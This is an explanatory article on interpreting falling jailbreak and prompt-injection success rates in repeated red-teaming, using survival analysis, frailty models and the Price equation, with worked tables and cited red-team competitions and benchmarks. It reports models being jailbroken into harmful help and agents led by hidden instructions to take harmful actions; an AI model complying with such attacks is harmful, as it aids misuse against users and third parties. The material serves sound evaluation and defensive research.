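# Declining attack success under repeated red-teaming: selection, real improvement and the limits of extrapolation

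## What a falling attack success rate measures

Red-teaming means attacking an AI system to find its failures before hostile users do. Red teams usually test a language model's refusals, looking for wordings or circumstances in which the model helps with something it should decline. They call each success a jailbreak. They most often report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of requests, on which the attack worked.

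Suppose a team tries each of 100 harmful requests on a model once a week and stops testing a request after it works. Thirty requests work in the first week, 14 in the second, and then 7, 4, 3 and 2. The model may have become safer if somebody repaired it during those weeks, but the same numbers could come from an unchanged model if the requests that were easy all along succeeded early and left the test.

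### Items, attempts and judges

The 100 requests are a pool, and each member of a pool is an item. In most campaigns the items are prompts, though a team can also attack a pool of model variants, such as several fine-tuned versions of one model. An attempt is one try at breaking one item. Repeating an attempt word for word makes sense because a language model's output is usually partly random, so a request that fails once can succeed later. An item's vulnerability, p, is the chance that a single attempt on it succeeds.

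The measured success rate also depends on how each attempt is judged. The judge may be a person, a program or another language model. *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter model to grade each reply on a five-level scale and counted the top two levels as jailbreaks. On a separate set of 749 cases with human labels, its verdicts differed from the human labels 17.1% of the time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which participants hid instructions in material that an AI agent would read, such as an email. For most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model scored whether the agent's reply concealed it.

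The choice of judge can affect the measured ASR more than anything about the model. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored attacks written in low-resource languages (those with little training text). The mean ASR was 96.0% with keyword matching and 2.7% with a language-model judge given detailed scoring instructions. So p is defined for an item together with a specified attack, model and judge. Changing judges partway through a campaign can by itself make the ASR fall or rise.

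An ASR also depends on its denominator and means little without it, yet many are reported without one. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition in which over 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models succeeded, or 3.4%. The average success rate per user session was 12.7%. The rate by target behaviour was 100%, because participants elicited every behaviour from every model at least once. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attacks succeeded on 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions, because participants saw the agent's reply before choosing whether to submit it for judging.

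### Survival, hazard and ASR@N

The vocabulary for "how long until it breaks" comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with times to death, relapse or breakdown. Let T be the number of the attempt on which an item first breaks. The survival function is the share of items still unbroken after t attempts:

$$S(t) = P(T > t), \qquad S(0) = 1.$$

The hazard is the chance that the next attempt succeeds on an item that has not yet broken. With attempts counted in whole numbers, as Topol counts them, it is

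$$h(t) = \frac{S(t-1) - S(t)}{S(t-1)}.$$

The numerator is the share of the original pool that breaks on attempt t. The denominator is the share that was still there to be broken, the survivors. ASR@N, the share of items broken at least once within N attempts, is whatever has not survived:

$$\text{ASR@}N = 1 - S(N).$$

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantity but calls it the "discovery function". Its unit of time is larger, because one "attempt" is a whole attack strategy that may run to ten conversational turns. A hazard of 10% per strategy is therefore not directly comparable to a hazard of 10% per message.

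Here is the invented campaign in these terms.

| Week (t) | Unbroken at start | Broken this week | Hazard h(t) | Survival S(t) | ASR@t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 30.0% | 0.70 | 30% |
| 2 | 70 | 14 | 20.0% | 0.56 | 44% |
| 3 | 56 | 7 | 12.5% | 0.49 | 51% |
| 4 | 49 | 4 | 8.2% | 0.45 | 55% |
| 5 | 45 | 3 | 6.7% | 0.42 | 58% |
| 6 | 42 | 2 | 4.8% | 0.40 | 60% |

For week two the formula gives (0.70 − 0.56) / 0.70, or 20%. One reader of this table can write that attack success doubled over six weeks, from 30% to 60%. Another can write that it fell from 30% to under 5%. Both are right. ASR@N can only go up, because nobody un-breaks an item, while the hazard is free to move either way. (A third reader, who divides all 60 successes by all 362 attempts, gets 16.6%.)

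A falling count of successes is weaker evidence than a falling hazard. If 100 requests started out unbroken and each surviving one had a steady 20% chance of breaking each week, the expected weekly counts would still fall from 20 to 16, 12.8 and 10.2, because fewer requests remain. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that successes are "front-loaded". With one automated method that refines a request in steps, 247 of the 477 successes against Fable 5 came at the first step. What that share implies about the hazard depends on how many runs were still unbroken at each later step. If there were several thousand runs, most were still unbroken at the later steps and the hazard must have dropped, but if there were only about 500, a steady hazard would produce much the same pattern.

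The campaign ends with 40 requests unbroken. Each would have needed more than six attempts to break, but how many more is unknown. Statisticians call such items censored. Dropping the 40 from the data would leave only requests that broke, while treating them as permanently safe would be a guess that no further attempt would succeed. Survival methods include each request for the attempts the team made, without assuming whether or when it would break after that.

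The same calculation works when items leave early. Suppose the budget shrinks after week four and the team drops 15 of the 45 unbroken requests at random. If 2 of the remaining 30 break in week five, the hazard is 2/30, and survival becomes 0.45 × 28/30 = 0.42, as in the table. This running product is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Topol uses. It requires the dropped items to be no easier or harder to break than the ones that stay, so dropping the hardest requests first will bias the result.

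### Three declines with one name

Talk of "declining attack success" runs together three comparisons in which different things stay fixed.

The table shows the decline across attempts on an unchanged model, provided nobody repaired anything. Topol found this decline in only one of three small models, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, whose hazard fell over ten identical attempts per prompt. Dziemian and colleagues plotted successes against attempts for 13 models and got roughly straight lines, so the success rate per attempt held about steady. That rate is not a hazard, though, because targets stayed in play after they broke and kept adding successes. Participants recorded 8,648 successes across 41 scenarios and 13 models, so they were clearly breaking the same targets many times.

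A round is a period of red-teaming between two changes to the model or its safeguards, so a decline across rounds includes the effect of any repairs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, works this way. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies describes finding attacks, reporting them and helping OpenAI and Anthropic fix them. The second round then tests a changed model. If the team also keeps working through its old list of unbroken items, the easiest items are already gone, and a lower success rate could come from the repairs or from the harder items that remain.

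The decline across model versions is measured by testing successive models on one fixed benchmark. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim volume of the International AI Safety Report, charts how often prompt-injection attacks succeed within ten attempts (ASR@10) against major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The success rates reported by developers fall slightly over time, but attackers with ten tries still succeed about half the time. Each new model faces the full set of attacks, including those that broke its predecessors, so the early loss of weak items cannot explain the drop. Another possible explanation is that the attacks are out of date. Dziemian and colleagues complain that static benchmarks retain attacks made for older generations of models, and a new model may resist these without being any harder to break with current ones.

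Some of the best-known evidence of progress compares model versions by the time needed to break them rather than by attack success rate. Davies reports that AISI needed about 10 minutes to break one model and over seven hours to break another released six months later. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as a 40-fold increase in the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse. It adds that the institute found universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called the change "a roughly 40-fold improvement". That may well be fair for biological misuse requests. But Davies also reports that breaking a single model took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds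 of harm. This 30-fold difference within one model is nearly as large as the difference between the two releases. Which requests a team includes in its pool, and which remain by the end, can therefore change a result about as much as a generation of safeguard work.

### Where the idea of frailty comes from

Engineers met this problem before AI researchers did. Proschan's *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (1963, reprinted in 2000) examined failures of the air-conditioning systems in a fleet of jet aircraft. In the pooled data, the failure rate seemed to fall over time, as if the equipment improved with use. Each plane's rate was constant, but the rates differed between planes, and pooling them produced the apparent improvement.

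Manufacturers put the same effect to work. Barlow, Proschan and Scheuer (1966), in *Statistical Estimation Procedures for the "Burn-In" Process*, describe running new components for a while before use, so that the few defective ones fail on the test bench. The comparison with red-teaming is tempting and goes wrong in one place. A factory throws away the components that fail, so the stock it ships really is better. A red team that crosses a broken prompt off its list has taken nothing away from the attacker, who can still type it. (For a pool of model variants the factory comparison does hold, if the developer discards the variants that break.)

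The word "frailty" comes from demography. Standard life tables, which show survival by age, ignore differences in people's natural capacity for long life. In *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979) built life tables that account for these differences. Frail people die earlier, so those who reach very old age are unusually robust, and a generation's death rate rises more slowly with age than any one member's risk of death. They concluded that ignoring this leads demographers to underestimate how fast individuals age and overestimate current life expectancy.

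The idea is older than its name. In *The Deviant Dynamics of Death in Heterogeneous Populations*, Vaupel and Yashin trace parts of it to Cournot's 1838 work on judicial decisions and note that researchers in several fields independently found key pieces of the mathematics. They define frailty as a relative risk, so a person with frailty 2 faces twice the standard death rate at every age. In red-teaming, frailty means lasting differences in items' vulnerability that the team cannot see in advance.

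*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) collects cases where the trend in a population differs from the trends in its members. For example, released prisoners reoffend less as the years pass, which looks like gradual reform. But the rate could equally fall because some were never going to reoffend, while the others stay at high risk and steadily return to prison, leaving fewer of them among those still free. The paper's oil example is closer to a red team's situation. Finding a given amount of oil has taken more and more drilling because the big, easy fields were found first, though geologists have presumably not become worse at their jobs. Similarly, a red team could improve its methods every week and still report fewer successes.

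### Selection and hardening

The falling hazard in the table has two main possible explanations, selection and hardening. If the cause is selection, the requests differed in vulnerability from the start and the most vulnerable broke early, which lowered the average vulnerability of the remaining requests without making any single request safer. If the cause is hardening, individual requests became less vulnerable because someone changed the model or its safeguards between weeks.

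The difference matters most for fresh requests, which come from the same source as the original 100 but have not been through earlier rounds of attack. If selection explains the whole decline, a first attempt on a fresh request in week seven succeeds about 30% of the time, as in week one. If hardening explains all of it, and the repairs protected every kind of request equally, the rate is nearer 5%. If both contributed, the rate is somewhere in between, and the weekly counts alone are not enough to determine where.

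## How selection lowers the observed rate when nothing improves

A red team, for example, might test 100 prompts against a model that does not change. Each attempt has a 0.3 probability of success for 20 of the prompts and 0.01 for the other 80. The team tries every prompt once, drops the ones that succeed, and repeats the process with the rest.

On the first attempt, an average of 6 of the 20 weak prompts and 0.8 of the 80 tough ones break, so the hazard is 6.8%. That leaves 14 weak prompts and 79.2 tough ones. Weak prompts now make up 15% of the pool instead of 20%, and this change alone makes the next attempt less likely to succeed.

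| Attempt | Weak prompts unbroken | Tough prompts unbroken | Weak share of survivors | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 80.0 | 20.0% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 14.0 | 79.2 | 15.0% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 9.8 | 78.4 | 11.1% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 4.8 | 76.8 | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| 11 | 0.6 | 72.4 | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 21 | 0.02 | 65.4 | 0.02% | 1.0% |

By attempt 11 the hazard has dropped by more than four fifths, although no p has changed. It can hardly fall further, because almost everything left has p = 0.01. Vaupel and Yashin note in *Heterogeneity's Ruses* that, in general, the observed rate in a mixture of two groups drifts towards that of the more robust group.

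These are expected values, and results from a real pool of 100 would scatter around them. On attempt 11 the team should expect 0.9 successes. About four times in ten it would get none and record a success rate of zero, even though the model still breaks on 1% of attempts.

### The variance rule

The size of each drop follows from a short calculation. Write E for an average over the prompts still unbroken just before attempt t. The hazard is their average vulnerability, h(t) = E[p]. A prompt with vulnerability p gets through the attempt unbroken with probability 1 − p, so in the next average each prompt counts in proportion to 1 − p:

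$$h(t+1) = \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{E[1-p]} = \frac{h(t) - E[p^2]}{1-h(t)}.$$

Since E[p²] equals the variance of p plus h(t)², this simplifies to

$$h(t+1) = h(t) - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p \text{ among survivors})}{1-h(t)}.$$

In the example the variance starts at 0.0135. Dividing by 0.932 gives 0.0144, which is the fall from 6.8% to 5.4%. At attempt 11, with hardly any weak prompts left, the variance is down to 0.00065 and the next drop is under a tenth of a percentage point. Selection uses up the differences that drive it, so the decline is steep at first and then fades. (If most of the pool is weak to begin with, the decline can speed up for a while, since a two-group pool varies most when the groups are equal in size.)

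If all prompts have the same p, the variance is zero and the hazard stays flat however many prompts break. At the other extreme, every p is either 0 or 1, as happens when a team resends identical text to a model that always gives the same reply. Every breakable prompt then breaks on the first attempt, and the hazard drops straight to zero because of the sampling settings.

The hazard also falls more slowly when the attack is weaker. Suppose the team uses an attack one tenth as effective, so that the weak prompts have p = 0.03 and the tough ones 0.001. The weak prompts are still thirty times easier to break than the tough ones, but over the first ten attempts the hazard falls only from 0.68% to 0.56%, because few prompts have broken and the pool has barely changed. An early demographic study, *Selective Fecundability and Contraceptive Effectiveness*, found the same pattern in women's monthly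 chances of conceiving, which it assumed were constant for each woman. The mix of women who had not yet conceived changed fastest without contraception, and more slowly the more effective the contraception was. Prompts that have survived a hundred weak attempts may be nearly as easy to break as new ones.

### Selection and real change in one equation

So far no p has changed. Vaupel and Zhang (2010), in *Attrition in heterogeneous cohorts*, prove a result that also covers the case where they do change. They treat time as continuous and write μ for an individual's hazard. In words, the change in the average hazard equals the average of the individual changes minus the variance of the hazard:

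$$\frac{d\bar{\mu}}{dt} = \overline{\left(\frac{d\mu}{dt}\right)} - \sigma^2_\mu.$$

The bar means an average over survivors. Almost nothing breaks over a very short interval, so the divisor 1 − h(t) from the discrete rule is close to 1 and drops out.

This equation separates the two explanations for a decline in a red-team campaign's success rate. The average individual change measures real change, which is negative if the model hardens and positive if the attackers learn. The variance term measures the effect of selection. A team that plots only its success rate sees the two effects combined.

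Vaupel and Zhang point out that the equation holds for any distribution of risk, whether individual hazards rise, fall or vary at random. The variance can never be negative, so selection can only lower the pooled hazard. A falling curve is therefore compatible with items getting harder to break, staying the same or getting easier. If the curve rises in a closed pool and chance is ruled out, the average surviving item must have become easier to break.

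Vaupel and Zhang's example concerns first births. Half of a group of childless women are married, with a first-birth rate of 0.5 a year, and half are unmarried, with a rate of 0.1. Both rates are rising by 0.02 a year. The variance of the rates is 0.04, so the group's rate falls by 0.02 a year even though every woman's rate is rising. The same can happen with prompts. If half have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.1, and attackers improve enough to add two percentage points to every p between the first attempt and the second, the hazard still falls from 30% to 26.3%.

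The version for separate attempts is older and comes from genetics. In 1970, George Price published an equation that splits any change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a remainder. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it for any measurable trait. If "fitness" is the chance of staying unbroken, 1 − p, and the trait is p itself, the selection part is exactly −Var(p)/(1 − h). The remainder is the average change in p among the items that survived the attempt.

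Frank insists that this remainder includes everything other than selection, even lightning strikes. For a red team, it includes safeguard updates, the attackers' growing skill, a new judge or a change in the model's sampling settings. If a patch lowers every p by two points in the same week that a better attack raises it by two, the remainder is zero, so "no real change" on this measure means only that there was no net change.

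Critics of Price's equation, including the biologist Martin Nowak, call it a tautology that explains nothing. Frank agrees that it is a mathematical identity but defends it as a useful way to separate causes. The criticism partly applies to red-teaming, because the equation accounts for a decline only if we already know the variance of p among the survivors, which a table of weekly successes does not include.

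Selection also shifts the average of any other trait correlated with vulnerability. In an example from Vaupel and Yashin, the price of tomatoes falls through the market day because shoppers buy the best ones first, but an anthropologist who sees the fall suspects that tomatoes spoil quickly. Similarly, if a model refuses mild requests less firmly than severe ones, the average severity of the red team's requests that have not yet succeeded will rise week by week, even though nobody has rewritten any of them.

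### Two formulas for the whole curve

The variance rule covers one step at a time. The next step requires the new variance, and calculating that requires knowing more about how the p values are distributed. Assuming a distribution determines the whole curve, and two such assumptions give formulas simple enough to use by hand.

The demographers' usual choice is gamma frailty. Each item has a constant hazard zλ, where λ is the pool's average hazard at the start and z is the item's frailty relative to that average. Frailty has mean 1 and variance γ and follows a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. An item's chance of being unbroken at time t is e^(−zλt). Averaging this over the gamma distribution gives the share of the pool unbroken, and the hazard follows from how fast that share shrinks:

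$$S(t) = (1+\gamma\lambda t)^{-1/\gamma}, \qquad h(t) = \frac{\lambda}{1+\gamma\lambda t}.$$

With λ = 0.1 and γ = 2, the hazard starts at 10% per attempt and falls to 3.3% after ten attempts. With γ = 0, the items are all alike, so the hazard stays at 10%.

The two formulas combine into h = λS^γ, in which time does not appear. This formula gives a quick estimate of how much decline selection alone would cause. If half the pool has broken, the hazard should be half its starting value when γ = 1 and about 7% below its starting value when γ = 0.1.

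For attempts counted one by one, the natural choice is a Beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. The average p at the start is α/(α + β). Fader, Hardie and colleagues (2018), in *“How to Project Customer Retention” Revisited*, use Bayes' theorem to show that the survivors of each trial still follow a Beta distribution, with α unchanged and β larger by one. By attempt t each survivor has failed to break t − 1 times, so

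$$h(t) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta+t-1}.$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 4.5, the hazard is 10% at attempt 1, 3.6% at attempt 10 and 0.5% at attempt 100. Most prompts have a p close to zero, and a minority are much easier to break. About 45% of the pool breaks within ten attempts and 80% within a hundred. So a team reporting a 0.5% success rate on its remaining prompts could be testing the last fifth of a pool after the rest had already broken, with no change to the model.

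In both the gamma and Beta formulas, one divided by the hazard rises in a straight line. In the Beta example, the survivors take 10 attempts per success at first, then 12, then 14, increasing by two at each step.

The campaign of 100 requests described earlier fits this shape quite well. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.93, an unchanged model would be expected to lose 30, 12, 7, 5, 3 and 3 requests over the six weeks. The invented team recorded 30, 14, 7, 4, 3 and 2.

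Marketing researchers Fader and Hardie (2007) tested the Beta formula on a company's twelve-year record of subscribers in *How to Project Customer Retention*. In the "Regular" segment, 36.9% of customers cancelled in the first year, but only 5.5% of those remaining did so in the twelfth. Fader and Hardie assumed that each customer's probability of cancelling stayed the same every year but differed between customers, and they fitted α and β to the first seven years. The formula gives 37.3% for the first year and 5.5% for the twelfth. It matches these rates closely without assuming that customers grow more loyal, which is the conventional explanation for the decline. One might similarly suppose that a model grows safer when its attack success rate falls.

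The model fits strikingly well while assuming that no customer ever changes, but that does not establish that none did. When Fader and colleagues refitted it to a shorter stretch of the data, the fit for the Regular segment held up, but both parameters roughly doubled for the company's "High End" customers, a sign that the model was wrong for that group. They then used a model that allowed each customer's chance of cancelling to change over time. Where that chance was not constant, it was more likely to rise than to fall, so individual customers were becoming less loyal while the group's retention rate improved.

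The choice of frailty distribution matters little early in a campaign but a great deal near the end. In *The Deviant Dynamics of Death*, Vaupel and Yashin compare three frailty distributions with the same mean and a variance of 2. When half the population survives, the risk of a person of average initial frailty is 4 times the observed rate if frailty is gamma-distributed, and 2.2 times if it is log-normal (that is, if the logarithm of frailty follows a bell curve). When only a tenth survives, the ratios are 100 and 5.6. In *Unobserved population heterogeneity*, Vaupel and Missov (2014) defend the gamma distribution because it is convenient and because, in a wide family of models, the frailty of the last survivors approaches a gamma distribution whatever it was at the start, though the log-normal figures are a reason not to rely too heavily on that result.

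Language model researchers use the same mathematics. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each harmful query a Beta-distributed chance of success. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the unsolved share of a benchmark shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts if all problems are equally hard, but can shrink far more slowly, as a power law, if their difficulty varies.

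### Improving attackers and a flat success rate

Demographers use "deceleration" for something more specific than a falling rate. A generation's death rate lags behind its members' risk, which rises roughly exponentially with age, and in extreme old age it levels off altogether. Frailty offers an explanation. Let the hazard of a person with average frailty be ae^(bt), growing at rate b, and let frailty again follow a gamma distribution with variance γ. The population's hazard is then

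$$\bar{\mu}(t) = \frac{a e^{bt}}{1+\frac{a\gamma}{b}\left(e^{bt}-1\right)},$$

which approaches b/γ and stays there.

The death rate levels off because selection comes to offset ageing. In this model the population's hazard grows at the rate b − γμ̄, as Vaupel and Missov show. Ageing contributes the constant b, and selection subtracts γμ̄, which grows with the hazard because a higher death rate removes frail people faster. Once μ̄ reaches b/γ, the two cancel and the curve goes flat, although everyone still alive continues to age. Vaupel and Zhang fitted a slightly extended version to Japanese women between 1980 and 2008 and estimated b at 0.14 a year and γ at 0.19, which puts the plateau at 0.73. In countries with long life expectancy, the actual death rate after age 110 is roughly constant at about 0.7, or an even chance of dying each year.

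In a red-team campaign, the attackers' learning plays the role of ageing. Suppose every item's hazard grows by 5% per attempt because the team keeps refining its methods, with γ = 1 and a starting hazard of 5%. With these numbers the pool starts on its plateau, so the pooled hazard stays at 5% throughout. After 28 attempts, the attackers are four times as effective against any given item, but the items they are still working on are, by original frailty, a quarter as vulnerable as the starting pool. Their current methods would succeed at a rate of about 20% per attempt on fresh items.

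If the same team starts from 20% instead, its pooled hazard falls towards 5%, reaching about 6% after 28 attempts, even though its methods again improve fourfold. A manager who saw only the curve might conclude that the team had run out of ideas.

The pooled rate stays exactly flat only while the attackers' success probability grows exponentially, which it can't do forever. When their progress slows, the effect of selection outweighs it and the pooled rate starts to drop. This drop looks just like the result of a model getting safer, even though it comes from the attackers' slower progress.

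A flat rate is also ambiguous. Vaupel and Missov note that infinitely many combinations of individual risk and frailty can produce a plateau. They single out two simple ones, one in which everybody is alike and nobody's risk changes, and another in which frailty follows a gamma distribution and each individual's risk rises exponentially. Similarly, a red team with a steady 5% success rate may have a uniform pool and a static method, or a varied pool and a rapidly improving method.

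The pooled curve can also rise and then fall. Vaupel and Yashin give the example of the divorce rate, which peaks some years into marriage. Suppose a few couples will never divorce and the rest face a risk that rises steadily with time. The overall rate rises until most of the vulnerable marriages have ended, then falls because the immune couples make up most of those still married, even though the risk for each remaining vulnerable couple keeps rising. A red team working on a pool that includes some unbreakable prompts would see the same rise and fall, and the decline would not mean that the model had become more resistant.

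### When the weaker model looks safer

Selection can also reverse a comparison between two models. Model A has half its prompts at p = 0.4 and half at 0.01, while model B has all its prompts at 0.05. The table adds model C, with half its prompts at 0.05 and half at 0.01.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard at attempt 1 | 20.5% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| Hazard at attempt 6 | 3.9% | 5.0% | 2.8% |
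| Hazard at attempt 11 | 1.3% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| Share broken within 10 attempts | 54% | 40% | 25% |
| Share broken within 20 attempts | 59% | 64% | 41% |

On the first attempt, A is four times as likely to break as B. From attempt 6 onwards A looks safer, and by attempt 11 its hazard is 1.3% against B's 5%. By then A has lost 54% of its prompts and B 40%. Demographers call this reversal a mortality crossover. They have found many between national populations, where the group with higher death rates in youth has lower ones in old age.

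The difference between A and B is partly real, because A's tough half is tougher than anything in B. A patient attacker will eventually do better against B, which has lost a larger share than A from 17 attempts on. Which model is safer depends on how many attempts the attacker can make.

A and C are a cleaner comparison because their tough halves are identical and A's weak half is far weaker. A is therefore at least as easy to break on every prompt and has lost more of its pool at every budget, yet its hazard at attempt 11 is only half of C's. Vaupel and Yashin use the same setup for an illustration in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, where two populations have equally robust groups but one population's frail group is frailer. That population loses its frail members early, while the other's frail members survive into old age and keep its death rate up.

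Selection can also have this effect when risk varies continuously within a population. In *The Deviant Dynamics of Death*, Vaupel and Yashin model two populations with gamma-distributed frailty, where each person in one has twice the risk of an equally frail person in the other. If the variance of frailty is 1.5 in the high-risk population and 1 in the low-risk one, the observed death rates cross when half of the low-risk population has died.

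Random assignment does not prevent these selection effects. Suppose a developer randomly splits a large set of prompts into two equal pools, each with the mix from the start of this section, and protects one with a safeguard that halves p for the weak prompts, from 0.3 to 0.15. On the first attempt, the hazard is 3.8% in the protected pool and 6.8% in the unprotected pool. At attempt 11, the protected pool has the higher hazard, 1.7% against 1.2%, because the safeguard has left more weak prompts unbroken and still under attack. Vaupel and Yashin describe the medical equivalent, a treatment that helps only frail patients and seems to lose its benefit as the trial goes on. They also describe the opposite error, in which a treatment that works fully on some patients and not at all on others who were equally at risk seems to grow stronger over time, because the patients it helps make up a growing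 share of the treated group.

In the developer's trial, 24% of prompts broke within ten attempts with the safeguard and 27% without it. This measure ranks the two pools correctly because it still counts the prompts that broke early.

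## Checking whether the red-team design removes the weakest items

The calculations so far apply to a team that stops testing a prompt once it breaks. Many teams work differently, and under some designs selection cannot lower the measured rate. It is therefore worth checking how the team chose its targets and what it counted before attributing a decline to selection.

### Three conditions for selection

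Selection occurs only if items differ in vulnerability, those differences persist from one attempt to the next, and broken items are removed from the count. The variance rule covers the first condition, since the variance is zero when every item has the same p. It assumes the second by giving each item one fixed p.

To drop that assumption, let an item's vulnerability be p₁ on the first attempt and p₂ on the second. The hazard on the second attempt is then

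$$h(2) = E[p_2] - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p_1, p_2)}{1-h(1)},$$

where E and Cov refer to the whole starting pool. The covariance measures how far the items that were weak on the first attempt are also weak on the second. If p never changes, the covariance equals the variance and the earlier rule returns. If p₁ and p₂ are unrelated, it is zero and there is no selection.

Suppose a team brings a new attack each week, and an unrelated set of 20 of the 100 prompts is easy for each attack, with the same p values as before (0.3 and 0.01). The prompts still differ as much within each week, but the hazard stays at 6.8%, because prompts that survived last week's attack are no more likely than others to survive this week's. Real pools probably fall in between, since a model may refuse some requests firmly under any attack and others only under certain wordings.

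The third condition is the easiest to check because it depends only on which prompts the team counts. In the earlier example, one unchanging attack is used on a pool of 20 weak and 80 tough prompts. If the team attacks all 100 on every pass, including those that have already broken, 6.8% of attempts succeed on the eleventh pass, just as on the first. If it counts only the prompts that have not yet broken, the success rate on the eleventh pass is 1.2%.

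| Design | Do broken items leave the count? | Can selection lower the measured rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop each item at its first success | Yes | Yes |
| Give every item the same number of attempts | No | No |
| Let attackers choose their targets | Only if attackers move on | Yes, but their choices can also raise it |
| Drop broken prompts from a benchmark | Yes, often before the reported test starts | Yes, including the first reported rate |
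| Withdraw broken model variants | Yes | Yes, and the remaining variants really are safer on average |

### How common designs affect the count

Stopping at the first success saves queries and fully meets the third condition. Talokar and colleagues do this by measuring time-to-first-jailbreak, which records only the first strategy that works on each harmful request. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* also counts first successes. With the same step-by-step method that gave front-loaded results for Fable 5, 364 of 670 successes against Fable 5.1 came at the first step, and the yield had fallen sharply by the third. The study attributes this to easy wins coming first, which is selection. But the method also rewrites the request at each step, so a later step is a different attack, and part of the drop could come from rewrites that are worse than the first version.

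Giving every behaviour the same number of attempts removes the problem but requires many more queries. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts on each of 100 harmful behaviours in every experiment, continuing even after an attack succeeded. The success rates on the first and hundredth attempts are therefore averages over the same behaviours, so selection cannot explain a fall between them.

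The same records also yield ASR@N without a fresh experiment. If an item broke on k of M attempts, the chance that a random set of N of those attempts contains at least one success is

$$1 - \binom{M-k}{N} \Big/ \binom{M}{N}.$$

For an item with 5 successes in 100 attempts, the chance of a break within 10 attempts is about 42%. Averaging this chance over all items gives ASR@N for every budget N up to M. A team that stops attacking each item at its first success can still count how many items broke by each attempt, but it can't tell how often a broken item would have broken again.

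Public competitions are harder to classify. In the competition Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants could switch freely between models and scenarios, and could keep attacking targets that had already been broken. The roughly constant success rate per attempt is not evidence that the targets were equally vulnerable, because attackers who find weak targets can return to them. In the example pool, a team that spends half its attempts on the 20 weak prompts and half on the rest succeeds 15.5% of the time, more than double the 6.8% it gets by spreading its attempts evenly.

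Prizes influence which targets participants attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a $171,800 prize pool that rewarded total breaks, speed and first breaks. A prize for total breaks draws participants back to easy targets, while a prize for first breaks pushes them towards targets that nobody has broken. The organisers also introduced new behaviours in four weekly waves, so participants kept receiving untested items. OpenAI's o3 joined late, when attackers had already practised, and the organisers say its late entry may have inflated its attack success rate.

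When attackers choose their targets, their success rate can fall even if nobody attacks the same item twice. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that, in one set-up, worked through ten tasks and chose which to attack next. If such an attacker starts with the tasks that look easiest, its success rate will fall because of the order alone.

Benchmark builders often drop prompts that already succeed without an attack before the reported test starts. *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (2026) first sent the unmodified prompts of AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, to the base model, which refused 93.65% of them, and then attacked with only the refused prompts. This is sensible if the aim is to measure what the attack adds, but the resulting ASR leaves out the 6% of prompts on which the model was weakest. The bias here is small, because if the attack broke half the remaining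 prompts, the rate on the full set could be at most 53%.

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tried about 12,000 prompts on 12 systems and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. Within each type of harm, they then took the 75 prompts that the most systems had answered safely, and two reviewers picked 24 of these. This removes both the weakest prompts, which many systems failed on, and those that hardly any system failed on. The remaining 264 should therefore differ less in vulnerability than the original set, which leaves less room for selection later.

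Each of those prompts had an unsafe-response rate of at least 2 in 12, or 16.7%, during screening. On the benchmark's own panel of eight systems, the same prompts without an attack drew unsafe responses only 11.08% of the time. The difference between the panels may explain the drop. Some prompts may also have passed screening through luck or judge error and then drawn fewer unsafe responses on the second test, which would lower the rate even if no system were safer.

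In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found evaluations that used as few as 40 prompts from a larger set, and they complain that researchers often don't explain their choice. A common reason for taking a subset is to focus on harder examples. Two studies that name the same benchmark may therefore have tested quite different sets of prompts.

### Dropping a prompt and withdrawing a model variant

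When a team drops a broken prompt, it changes only its test. Suppose the p values of a pool of prompts follow the Beta distribution used earlier, with α = 0.5 and β = 4.5, so that the average is 10%. After ten attempts on each, 55% of the prompts remain unbroken, and their average p is 3.3%. An attacker can still use any of the original prompts and succeed 10% of the time on average. An attacker who has seen the team's list of broken prompts can do better, because those prompts have an average p of 18%.

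With model variants the arithmetic is identical but the consequence is different, because users only ever meet the variant that the developer ships. Let an attempt now be one attack, drawn at random from a fixed set, on one variant. If the variants' p values follow the same distribution, a variant that is unbroken after ten attempts has an expected p of

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+4.5+10} = 3.3\%.$$

The survivor is harder to break than the average untested variant, which has a 10% attack success rate, but easier to break than the 0% its clean record might suggest. It has a 23% chance of breaking within the next ten attempts, against 45% for an untested variant.

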